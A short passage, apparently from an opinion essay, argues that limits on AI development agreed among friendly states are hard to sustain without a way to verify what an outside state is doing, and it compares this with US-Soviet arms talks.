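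The two are harder to separate when the subject is a limit on development. The members of the strict group would hold back while the fourth state did not, and the longer they did so, the more of their lead they would lose. A letter in The Straits Times suggests approaching China through what both sides stand to lose, as the superpowers did in their talks on strategic arms. That is a sensible opening, but the Americans and Soviets could count each other's missile silos from space. Without a comparable way to check AI development, a strict limit among friendly states can last only as long as their lead over whoever they left out.
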